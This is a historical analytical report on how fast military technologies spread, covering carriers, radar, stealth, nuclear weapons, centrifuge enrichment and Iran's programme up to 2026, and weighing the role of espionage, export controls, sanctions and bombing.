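Aircraft carriers are his example of a method that is demanding on both counts. A navy needs the ship, aircraft that can land on it, escorts, supply vessels and years of practice, and its admirals must accept that the battleship no longer decides battles. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its air force, not its navy, controlled the aircraft on board until 1939. Japan and the United States, which each had a carrier by 1922, went further than Britain in massing carriers together. Japan used six in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

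Twenty years after that attack, Germany had abandoned its only carrier unfinished and the Soviet Union had none. China bought its first carrier from Ukraine as an unfinished hull and put it into service in 2012.

Carrier hulls, however, spread faster than the method of using them. After the Second World War Britain sold off surplus carriers, and by the early 1960s about ten navies had operated one, including those of Argentina, Brazil and India. Counted by possession, $W(9)$ for the carrier is therefore a little over forty years. But Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Argentina later gave theirs up, and few of the ten could ever use them as the American navy did. The window is decades longer if we count only navies that had mastered the method.

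The theory's weak point is organisational capital, because if a navy fails with carriers, one can always blame the failure on a lack of it. Horowitz tries to avoid this problem by measuring organisational capital before the outcome, but spending on experimentation and an institution's age are only rough measures of it. The theory's financial half is easier to check, and it fits the fast cases here. Chlorine was cheap and British industry already made it, while Germany could pay for dreadnoughts and already had a fleet organised around battleships.

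### Radar, the bomb and stealth compared

Brow set out to measure how long a technological advantage lasts. He compared radar in Britain and Germany, the American atomic monopoly, and stealth. He judged each on political setting, industrial base, secrecy and integration, meaning fitting a technology into a strategy and a way of operating.

Radar is his best case for integration. German sets were more accurate, and Germany had a good early-warning set, the Freya, by 1938. Britain's stations, called Chain Home, were crude. But the British had a clear purpose, to prevent a repeat of the bombing of London in the First World War, and Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding connected the stations to a central command that sent up fighters only when attackers were coming. German units mostly relied on what their own radar detected. All the British radar in place by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one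 battleship.

Secrecy helped protect British radar, and so did German assumptions. German aircraft picked up the British signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. In July 1940 the German air force's survey of British defences left out the radar network.

| Technology | Brow's length of advantage | Time until a rival had the technology |
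|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | about nine months, in 1940 | none: Germany already had it |
| Atomic bomb | four years, 1945–49 | four years |
| Stealth aircraft | nearly twenty years, to 2002 | 34 years |

Not all the periods Brow measures are proliferation windows. Radar had already spread when Britain gained its advantage by using it better. His nine months for that advantage is also generous, since British historians usually date the Battle of Britain from July to October 1940. He starts the stealth advantage in the mid-1980s because the Americans were confident by 1984 that they had a technological lead. He wrongly says they had not yet fielded a stealth combat aircraft, but the F-117 had entered service in 1983. He ends the advantage in 2002, when a Washington research centre published its first papers on how rivals might keep American forces at a distance. That date reflects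 countermeasures rather than the spread of stealth, since China did not have its own stealth fighter until fifteen years later.

He concludes that integration and an unstable political setting mattered most for gaining an advantage, and that secrecy added only a little time. He also concludes that an advantage, once gained, lasts mainly as long as the rival cannot match the technology. He ranks industrial capacity low only because he assumes any serious competitor already has it.

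Capacity is also what he measures least well. He uses an index that adds up each state's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, steel, energy use and population. The Soviet Union ranked above the United States on that index throughout the 1980s, when the Soviets had no stealth aircraft, and China ranked above the United States in 2007, ten years before the J-20 entered service. The index therefore cannot identify which states are able to build a stealth fighter. The Gillis' concept of absorptive capacity is better suited to that but much harder to measure.

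The ranking rests on three cases and four factors, so it is a careful reader's judgement of history rather than a measurement. He seems too dismissive of secrecy in the case of stealth, where hiding the success may have kept rivals from starting for years. His view seems to fit the atomic bomb better, since Soviet spies were inside the project.

### Why civilian technology seems to spread faster

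Comin and Hobijn found that later inventions reach countries sooner. That is compatible with the Gillis' finding, because the two studies count different events. For Comin and Hobijn, a country adopts the mobile phone when its people start using phones, whoever makes them. The Gillis ask whether a country can build a leading weapon itself. Only a handful of firms can make a modern jet engine, but almost every country has jet airliners. If one counted only the countries that could build a new civilian product at the leading standard, much of the acceleration might disappear. The Gillis give the example of Google and Microsoft, which struggled to match Apple's phones and tablets even though they faced none of the secrecy that surrounds weapons.

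The standard of comparison also differs. An adoption lag ends with the first use of any version, however old, while a fighter has to face the best one its enemy has. Because the best fighters keep improving, a follower can spend decades trying to catch up and still count as late. Sales bans widen the gap further. The American government, for example, has refused to sell the F-22 to anyone.

The two trends should therefore meet where a weapon consists largely of civilian parts that anyone can buy. Other companies have already perfected the complex components, and the follower only has to assemble them. The Gillis underrated this possibility. In the 2019 interview Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost disappeared, because drones were vulnerable and reliable ones were hard to develop. Three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and both armies were soon using small commercial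 drones in very large numbers.

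## How fast did nuclear weapons spread after 1945?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, about an eighth of the time China later took to follow the first stealth aircraft with its own. The bomb spread much more slowly after that, as the table below shows.

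The table also covers the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one.

| State | First atomic bomb | Years after the first American test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after the first American test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 0 | 1 November 1952 | 0 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | 8 November 1957 | 5.0 |
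| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 |
| Israel | about 1967, untested | about 22 | not known | – |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28.8 | 1998, disputed | 45.5 |
| South Africa (since disarmed) | about 1979, untested | about 34 | none | – |
| Pakistan | about 1990, tested 1998 | about 45 | none | – |
| North Korea | 25 May 2009 | 63.9 | 2017, by its own account | 64.8 |

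The South African and Pakistani dates follow Hymans's project lengths. Israel's date is the least certain. According to the history website Bunk, Israel crossed the threshold in 1967, while Hymans's figures imply 1973. *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* uses September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a flash that was probably a nuclear test. It also mentions reports that Israel had worked so closely with France that the French test of 1960 in effect created two nuclear states. Israel's lag could therefore be between 15 and 34 years.

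The first five states acquired nuclear weapons within about nineteen years, and the next five took almost forty-five more. After China, the fifth, the gaps between new nuclear states were roughly 3, 7, 5, 11 and 19 years. No state has acquired nuclear weapons since 2009.

The hydrogen bomb reached its second owner faster than the atomic bomb did. Brow puts the Soviet lag at only nine months, based on an August 1953 test of a bomb containing some fusion fuel. Most of that bomb's energy came from fission, so the table uses the 1955 test. The lag was short partly because the two countries were working on the hydrogen bomb at the same time. Soviet physicists had begun studying it in 1948, before their first atomic test, and President Truman ordered a full American effort in January 1950, after that test. Both countries also already had plants that made bomb material. China tested its first hydrogen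 bomb two years and eight months after its first atomic bomb, ahead of France, which had tested an atomic bomb earlier.

### The bottleneck was the material

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either uranium enriched in its rarer form or plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. Other countries could work out the rest. In September 1945 the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, said publicly that the bomb had involved no new fundamental principles and other countries could probably build one within a few years.

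The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, cost about $20 billion at 1996 prices. More than four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. In 1940 Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, guessed that a bomb would cost about as much as the Soviet Union's largest hydroelectric plant, which was too low by several orders of magnitude.

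Britain's experience shows how little know-how helped without fissile material. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had their tacit knowledge as well as the basic design. Congress ended the sharing of nuclear secrets in 1946, and Britain then had to build its own reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium. It tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

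The American government understood the bottleneck and tried to control it. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, describes a wartime attempt to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium ore. The Americans came close to a monopoly of rich ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet miners often had to work with ore of 1 or 2 per cent. But the Soviet Union could make up for poor ore by mining and processing more of it, and Stalin had told Kurchatov not to worry about the cost.

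### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Brow counts at least two Soviet spies at Los Alamos by January 1945. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet design laboratory, later told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design but decided to copy the American one first because they knew it worked.

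The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb*, believes the stolen secrets saved months or even years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Burr (2009), citing the same book, puts the saving at a year or two. Kurchatov told a senior official that espionage had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

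In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the Soviet bomb. This is consistent with Khariton's admission that they copied the American design, because they still had to produce the plutonium. The Soviet Union had the design in 1945 but did not start its first large plutonium reactor until 1948, and it tested the bomb in 1949.

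The Soviets tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951. If the stolen blueprint saved only design work, it saved at most about two years, and probably less, since copying the American bomb had taken up some of the designers' time. The spies may have saved more time earlier. According to Brow, Soviet scientists learned about plutonium early in 1943, more than two years before the rest of the world, which could have kept them from wasting effort on worse methods. Still, without any spies the American monopoly would probably have lasted six or seven years, not decades.

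The Soviet Union had help besides espionage. The Americans published an account of their project in 1945, and German specialists were producing uranium metal near Moscow by 1946. The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown everyone that an atomic bomb was possible, which no government can keep secret once it has used one. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, calls this knowledge an incalculable advantage.

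### What American intelligence predicted

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew more than anyone about what it took to make a bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* counts three different estimates he gave, over three months in 1945, of how long the Soviets would need to build one. One estimate was ten years. Brow reports that he also expected the American monopoly to last at least twenty years.

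The intelligence analysts came closer, but their forecasts got worse over time.

| Date of forecast | When American analysts expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |
| 24 August 1949 | the same |
| 20 September 1949 | still mid-1953 most probably |

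*Dates from Steury and Burr.*

The Soviet test came five days after the August forecast. By the September forecast, American scientists had been studying the bomb's fallout for more than two weeks.

Steury traces the error to the analysts' estimate of Soviet uranium. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed little usable ore in the Soviet Union, and did not know that the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals by 1946. A chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when all American factories together made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much calcium was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts dismissed this evidence, though it was good, because they believed the Soviet Union did not have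 enough ore.

In June 1947 the same analysts calculated that the Soviets could not have a bomb before January 1950. They assumed that the Soviet Union had at best just started a small test reactor, and would then match the American pace of 31 months from first reactor to first bomb. They were almost exactly right about the pace but wrong about the starting date, because the first Soviet reactor had been running since 25 December 1946. The Soviet bomb test came 32 months after that date.

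The match also means that over this stretch the Soviet Union, with a stolen design, went no faster than the country that had to invent one. The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter show the same pattern. But the Soviets were rebuilding a country wrecked by war and using poor ore, so the spies may have made up for those handicaps.

The Soviet government hoped to keep its first nuclear test secret, but the US Air Force had begun routine flights with filters that could catch radioactive dust. On 3 September 1949, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska set off the detection system's 112th alert, the first that wasn't a false alarm. The system had been in regular operation only since that spring. If the Soviets had tested a year earlier, the Americans might not have known that they had lost their monopoly.

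### Why later projects took longer

Successful bomb projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen. The slowdown is surprising because most of the science was no longer secret by then. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) blames bad management.

A bomb project needs a large number of scientists and engineers to do difficult work carefully for years. He argues that they do this when they control their own work, and stop when politicians bully them. A strong civil service makes it hard for leaders to interfere, but a ruler who can dismiss or jail anyone he likes usually does interfere, and the more he wants the bomb, the more damage he does. Most early projects were in developed countries with strong institutions, and most later ones were not.

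His best example is Iraq. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the engineer Mahdi Obeidi how long he would need to get the first centrifuge running. Centrifuges are machines for enriching uranium. Obeidi thought he needed two years but was afraid to say so, and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had no weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought a full set of equipment from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and in 2003 inspectors found much of it still in packing crates.

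China, an apparent counterexample, built a bomb in nine years despite being poor and in turmoil. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the project's experts from political interference. They finished three years ahead of schedule, before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and sent many scientists to work on farms. The nuclear submarine project was still unfinished then, and it stalled.

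The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann reviewed Hymans's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). He pointed out that Stalin's Soviet Union was the kind of state that should have failed by Hymans's argument, but it had the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history. The United States, which had the fastest, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government quality that Hymans used.

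Gaurav Kampani objected to the Iraqi case. He noted that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still made little progress, while the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. He argued that Iraq lacked the trained people and the industry a nuclear bomb requires. This is the absorptive capacity described in the previous section, and it explains Iraq's record at least as well as Kamel's bullying does. The two explanations are hard to separate, because states with weak institutions tend to have weak industry too.

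Treaties and export controls might instead explain the slowdown, but Hymans argues that governments did not enforce them seriously until the 1990s, about twenty years after it began. However, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) shows how outside pressure could work without strict treaty enforcement. Foreigners watch a country's nuclear work more closely when it has civilian nuclear power, so they are more likely to notice a weapons project. The country also has more to lose if its suppliers cut it off.

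Gartzke and Kroenig report a 2014 study by Bleek and Lorber, which found that a state is less likely to want its own bomb if an ally promises it nuclear protection. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that a state gets the bomb only if it faces a serious threat and either is strong enough to build one despite its enemies or has an ally that protects it while it builds but that it does not fully trust. On this account, many of the states most able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, never did because the United States protected them.

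By 1970 most capable states either had the bomb or had decided they could do without it, so the new projects came mostly from weaker countries. This would explain part of Hymans's trend even if the bomb was as hard to make as before.

### The states that stopped

The seven projects that did not succeed ended in different ways.

| State | Project dates, from Hymans | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1970–78 | The United States put pressure on its ally to stop |
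| Libya | 1970–2003 | Gaddafi gave up a project that had never worked |
| Yugoslavia | 1974–87 | The project made almost no progress |
| Brazil | 1978–90 | A new civilian government ended it as relations with Argentina improved |
| Iraq | 1982–91 | Iraq lost the Gulf War, and inspectors found the sites |
| Syria | 2001–07 | Israel bombed the reactor site |
| Iran | from 1985 | Still no bomb |

Bad management or weak industry fits Libya and Yugoslavia best, and much of what happened in Iraq. It does not fit South Korea, which had capable engineers and an ally that could threaten to withdraw its protection. Syria provides little evidence for or against either explanation, because the Israeli air force ended its program early by bombing its reactor.

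Iran is the hardest to classify. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, so counting every year since 1985 as a year of trying overstates the effort. In 2025 American and Israeli aircraft bombed its enrichment plants. In 2012 Hymans had warned against such attacks because he thought Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor had turned Saddam's vague interest into a dedicated project by uniting the scientists behind him.

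South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six and dismantled them by 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had thousands of Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and sent them all to Russia by 1996. Historians do not usually count these three as possessors, because Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

Many more states stopped before launching a weapons programme. Bleek counts 14 that only explored one, including Sweden and Switzerland. (His other publisher's notice of the paper gives 16 launched programmes instead of 17, which would raise the count to 15.) Political scientists also count the countries that reached nuclear latency, meaning the capacity to build a bomb whether or not they tried. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries did, and only ten of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Bleek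 also counts 31 countries that explored a weapons programme, but his list is different.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four states had tested a nuclear weapon, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. At the end of the 1970s there were at most eight, counting India, which had carried out one test and described it as a peaceful explosion. In 2026 there are nine.

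Kennedy's number was a reasonable estimate of how many countries would be able to build the bomb, since 31 had that capacity by 2012, but he overestimated how many would choose to. He also made the forecast conditional, saying he feared this outcome "unless we are successful" in preventing it. American officials then spent years pressing allies and suppliers to help prevent it, partly because forecasts like his had frightened them. Miller suggests that such predictions may have been partly self-defeating. The small number of nuclear states is therefore weak evidence that the danger was never serious.

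Later forecasters also overestimated how fast the bomb would spread, even though they could see that the spread had slowed. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would not find the bomb difficult to make. In the 1990s, most American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000. Officials then moved the date to 2005, to 2010 and to 2015.

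Kennedy and the later forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons because most of the dozens of countries they were judging did not want the bomb enough to pay for it or annoy an ally. The analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, four years late, made the opposite error. They were judging one rival that badly wanted the bomb, and they underestimated what it could do with poor ore. Better technical knowledge would have improved the Soviet forecast, but Kennedy needed a better guess about what other governments wanted.

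## How did uranium enrichment spread despite export controls?

Fissile material was the bottleneck for the first atomic bombs, and from the 1960s the gas centrifuge made it much cheaper to produce. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of the lighter form, uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. The two are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight. Most of the separation work comes early, so a country that has reached 60 per cent is already close to weapons grade.

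The wartime plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The plant covered 44 acres under one roof, employed 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge spins the gas instead, much as a dairy separates cream from milk. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp estimated that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run off a single diesel generator. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put the price of such a plant in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

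Such a plant is also hard to find because it uses little power and can look like any other industrial building from outside. Governments have a lawful reason to own one, too, because centrifuges are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. Kemp and two colleagues wrote in Physics Today (2008) that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of bombs a year.

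### From a Soviet institute to Pakistan

The Manhattan Project tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges but gave up because the machines kept breaking down. After the war, the Soviet government put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on centrifuges at an institute on the Black Sea. By the early 1950s, a group that included the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe had built a reliable centrifuge far simpler than any in the West.

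The Soviet Union released Zippe in the summer of 1956, and American intelligence officers were waiting for him. He briefed officials in Washington in early 1957, then spent 1958 to 1960 rebuilding the centrifuge in a small laboratory at the University of Virginia. The United States trailed the Soviet Union by about seven years. The rebuilding took only two of those years, and Zippe was a Soviet prisoner for most of the others.

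American officials saw almost at once that other countries could also build gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a 1960 memorandum estimating that 20 to 30 other countries had the necessary skills. West Germany had the most complete programme in the world, and neither its work nor the Dutch programme was secret. Brazil had already bought some machines. The State Department expected the Germans to resist secrecy because their neighbours might take it as a sign of a bomb project. Even so, the collection dates an understanding on secrecy between the Americans, British, Germans and Dutch to 1960.

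The three European countries later pooled their work in a company called Urenco, which Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* dates to 1971. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for Urenco in the Netherlands. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he copied the blueprints, took them home and used his European contacts to buy equipment for a secret plant at Kahuta. The American government tried only half-heartedly to stop the purchases because it had other Cold War priorities.

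By the mid-1980s Pakistan was making highly enriched uranium, which showed that a poorer country could do it, and Iraq and Iran both started centrifuge programmes in 1987. A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, began selling centrifuge technology abroad. Iraq turned him down, fearing a trap, but Iran, Libya and North Korea dealt with him.

| Follower | Source of the technology | Work began | Result | Lag in years |
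|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Zippe in person | 1958 | working machines, 1960 | 2 |
| Pakistan | Khan, with stolen blueprints | about 1975 | highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s | about 10 |
| Iraq | a published American design, then German engineers | 1987 | tested a machine, January 1991 | over 3, with no plant |
| Iran | parts and blueprints from Khan | 1987 | first full group of linked machines, April 2006 | 19 |
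| Libya | parts and blueprints from Khan | 1990s | gave up in 2003 | never |
| North Korea | Khan | 1990s | showed a plant to an American visitor, 2010 | 10 to 20 |

The lags grew as centrifuge technology spread from country to country, even though each follower had better evidence than the last that it worked. One possible reason is that later followers had less direct help from people with experience. The United States had Zippe himself, Pakistan had Khan, who had worked inside the European programme, and Iran had a foreign supplier and second-hand parts. This fits the Tanegashima case, where the smith had two guns to copy but still needed a teacher. But the United States was also far richer than Iran, and the table can't separate the effect of expertise from that of wealth.

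### Kemp's case against supply controls

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. By his count, as reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment plants built them without outside help.

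Kemp's most striking example of speed comes from the American programme. After Zippe's work in Virginia, the Atomic Energy Commission paid Union Carbide to build a small cascade, a group of centrifuges linked together. A team of no more than 15 people built it in 15 months and learned to make every component itself. The team had Zippe's design and the backing of a large American company, so 15 months is close to the minimum.

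Union Carbide's own forecasters were more cautious. In 1960 they thought an industrial country such as Sweden would need about 5 years to produce highly enriched uranium, an intermediate one such as Israel or Brazil 6.5 years, and a non-industrial one such as Egypt 8 years with outside help. In 1964 they raised these estimates to roughly 8, 9 and 9 years. They also estimated that knowing about American developments would cut the industrial country's time to 5 years and the intermediate country's to 7, which implies that secrecy would delay such countries by two or three years.

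Centrifuges can spread more easily than stealth fighters because the standard a follower has to meet doesn't change. A 1960s centrifuge still makes uranium good enough for a bomb. As Kemp puts it, nuclear weapons technologies "have remained static" while states have become more capable. He therefore wants governments to put less effort into blocking sales and more into addressing the reasons states want the bomb. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he points out that most countries with centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

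Kemp would keep export controls. He accepts that they force a state to develop its own machines and spend time fixing faults, and that they slow the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other enrichment methods. Technical difficulty can also slow the spread without any rule. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, records that the United States abandoned its laser enrichment programme in 1999, after spending 27 years and more than $2 billion on it.

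### What the buyers' delays show

Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all looked abroad for centrifuges, which is odd if nearly any state can build one. According to ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraq started without help, using an inefficient, decades-old American design that anyone could read about. By early 1988 the Iraqis were struggling to make the parts and run test machines, and they turned to a German firm, H+H. With help from German engineers, they tested a modified Urenco machine just before the Gulf War began in January 1991.

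Kemp blames Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, on their own institutions. This is close to Hymans's account of botched bomb projects, and Kemp concedes that controls make such weaknesses worse. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many future bomb-seekers will resemble Libya, and Kemp expects few. But his 14 countries include industrial states that had little need of a bomb, and the states that wanted one badly enough to break the rules have often been less capable. His count is good evidence that controls can't stop a competent state, but much weaker evidence about how long they delay an incompetent one.

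Buying parts abroad is also weak evidence that a country could not have made them itself. A government in a hurry will buy a finished part rather than learn to make it, even if this later leaves it dependent on a smuggler.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Its early rules covered equipment made specially for nuclear work. Pakistan bought much of what it needed as dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial items with a nuclear use. The group did not agree to control those until 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's purchases. By then Iran had been a customer of A. Q. Khan for five years. Pakistan never joined the group, so the rules did not bind the country where Khan worked. They probably still had an effect, because they left Iran and Libya to buy Pakistan's old stock from Khan.

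Later enforcement was tougher. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, and Libya gave up its programme two months later.

Exporters can also loosen the rules. In July 2026 President Trump approved a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, thinks the agreement makes other countries more likely to start enriching uranium, as quoted in the association's *Trump's Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal Compromises Essential Nonproliferation Guardrails* (2026).

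### Iran from 1987 to 2026

Iran later told the IAEA that it received its first centrifuge blueprints and components from abroad in 1987. The programme stayed secret until August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group and Western intelligence services revealed a plant at Natanz. Inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from another country.

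Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 under pressure from Britain, France and Germany. It resumed making centrifuges in June 2004 and enriching uranium in early 2006, and that April it tested its first complete cascade, of 164 machines. By 2014 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, mostly of the old type that Khan had sold.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,000 and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed its limits. On 16 April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, according to ABC News'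 *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026).

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States later joined. The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Newsday reported that US lawmakers had heard that the American strikes also destroyed Iran's only plant for making uranium metal, which a bomb needs, and that replacing it would take years.

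The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a much larger war, and hit Natanz on 21 March. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), an April ceasefire and a June memorandum between Washington and Tehran were followed by renewed fighting in July, with talks stalled.

In late October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the bombed sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the 2025 strikes. The IAEA considers that stockpile potentially enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, according to JNS. Most of it probably survived. American intelligence thought in 2025 that nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium lay under rubble at Isfahan and Fordow.

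Nobody outside Iran can check this, because inspectors have not returned to any bombed site since June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" that month.

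### How much time did each measure add?

Iran took 19 years to get from its first purchases to its first full cascade. Union Carbide's 1964 forecast allowed about nine years for a country with little industry and foreign help, and Pakistan took about that long to make highly enriched uranium. Iran was roughly ten years slower than expected. Its suspension of enrichment from 2003 to 2006 explains about two of those years. Export controls account for at most the other eight, which also include delays from the last year of the war with Iraq, Khan's poor parts and any periods when Iran's leaders weren't trying hard.

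Sanctions did little directly to slow Iran's enrichment program. The UN Security Council demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006 and imposed its first sanctions that December, yet Iran's number of centrifuges grew more than a hundredfold by 2014. But sanctions did give Iran a reason to accept the 2015 nuclear agreement, so they contributed to the delay that agreement produced.

The best-known sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that journalists have traced to the American and Israeli governments. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them within months and its output of enriched uranium kept growing, so the worm probably delayed the programme by a year at most. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge factory at Natanz in July 2020, and a second attack, probably Israeli, hit the site on 11 April 2021. Five days later,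 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, so the second attack may have shortened the window overall, despite any damage it did.

The 2015 agreement held Iran back for almost four years, until May 2019, and Iran then took nearly two more to reach 60 per cent enrichment. The agreement therefore delayed Iran by four to six years, if Iran would otherwise have kept expanding at its earlier pace.

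Bombing has stopped enrichment at Iran's known plants for about a year and a half so far. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials blame the damage for the halt. The delay will grow if the plants stay in ruins, but it would be much shorter if Iran had a working plant in the tunnels at Isfahan.

| Measure | Period | Rough time added |
|---|---|---|
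| Export controls, along with war, poor parts and hesitation | 1987–2006 | up to 8 years |
| Negotiated suspension | 2003–2006 | 2 years |
| Sanctions | from 2006 | little directly |
| Sabotage | 2010–2021 | 1 year at most, perhaps less than nothing |
| The 2015 agreement | 2015–2021 | 4 to 6 years |
| Bombing | from June 2025 | 1.5 years so far |

Even using the highest estimate for each, these delays account for about 18 of the 39 years since 1987. Adding the nine years forecast for the work itself leaves about twelve in which Iran could apparently have gone further but did not. Iran seems to have stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, and in July 2022 an adviser to the supreme leader said the country was technically able to make a bomb but had not decided to. Iran's long window therefore supports Kemp's view that motive is important, but the slow first 19 years count against his view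 that controls hardly matter.

The bombing may also have changed Iran's motive for enriching uranium. Iran responded to the strikes by threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* warned in May 2026 that the strikes may have ruined the chance of an effective agreement for years. By November, Iran was raising the prospect of enriching to 90 per cent, Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

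## How did missiles and armed drones reach so many states and armed groups?

Azerbaijan ordered armed drones from the Turkish company Baykar in June 2020 and was using them against Armenian forces that autumn. The drones were finished weapons, and Turkish contractors may have flown them at first. Iran, by contrast, had needed 19 years to get its first full group of centrifuges running with A. Q. Khan's parts and blueprints, which left it with years of engineering to do.

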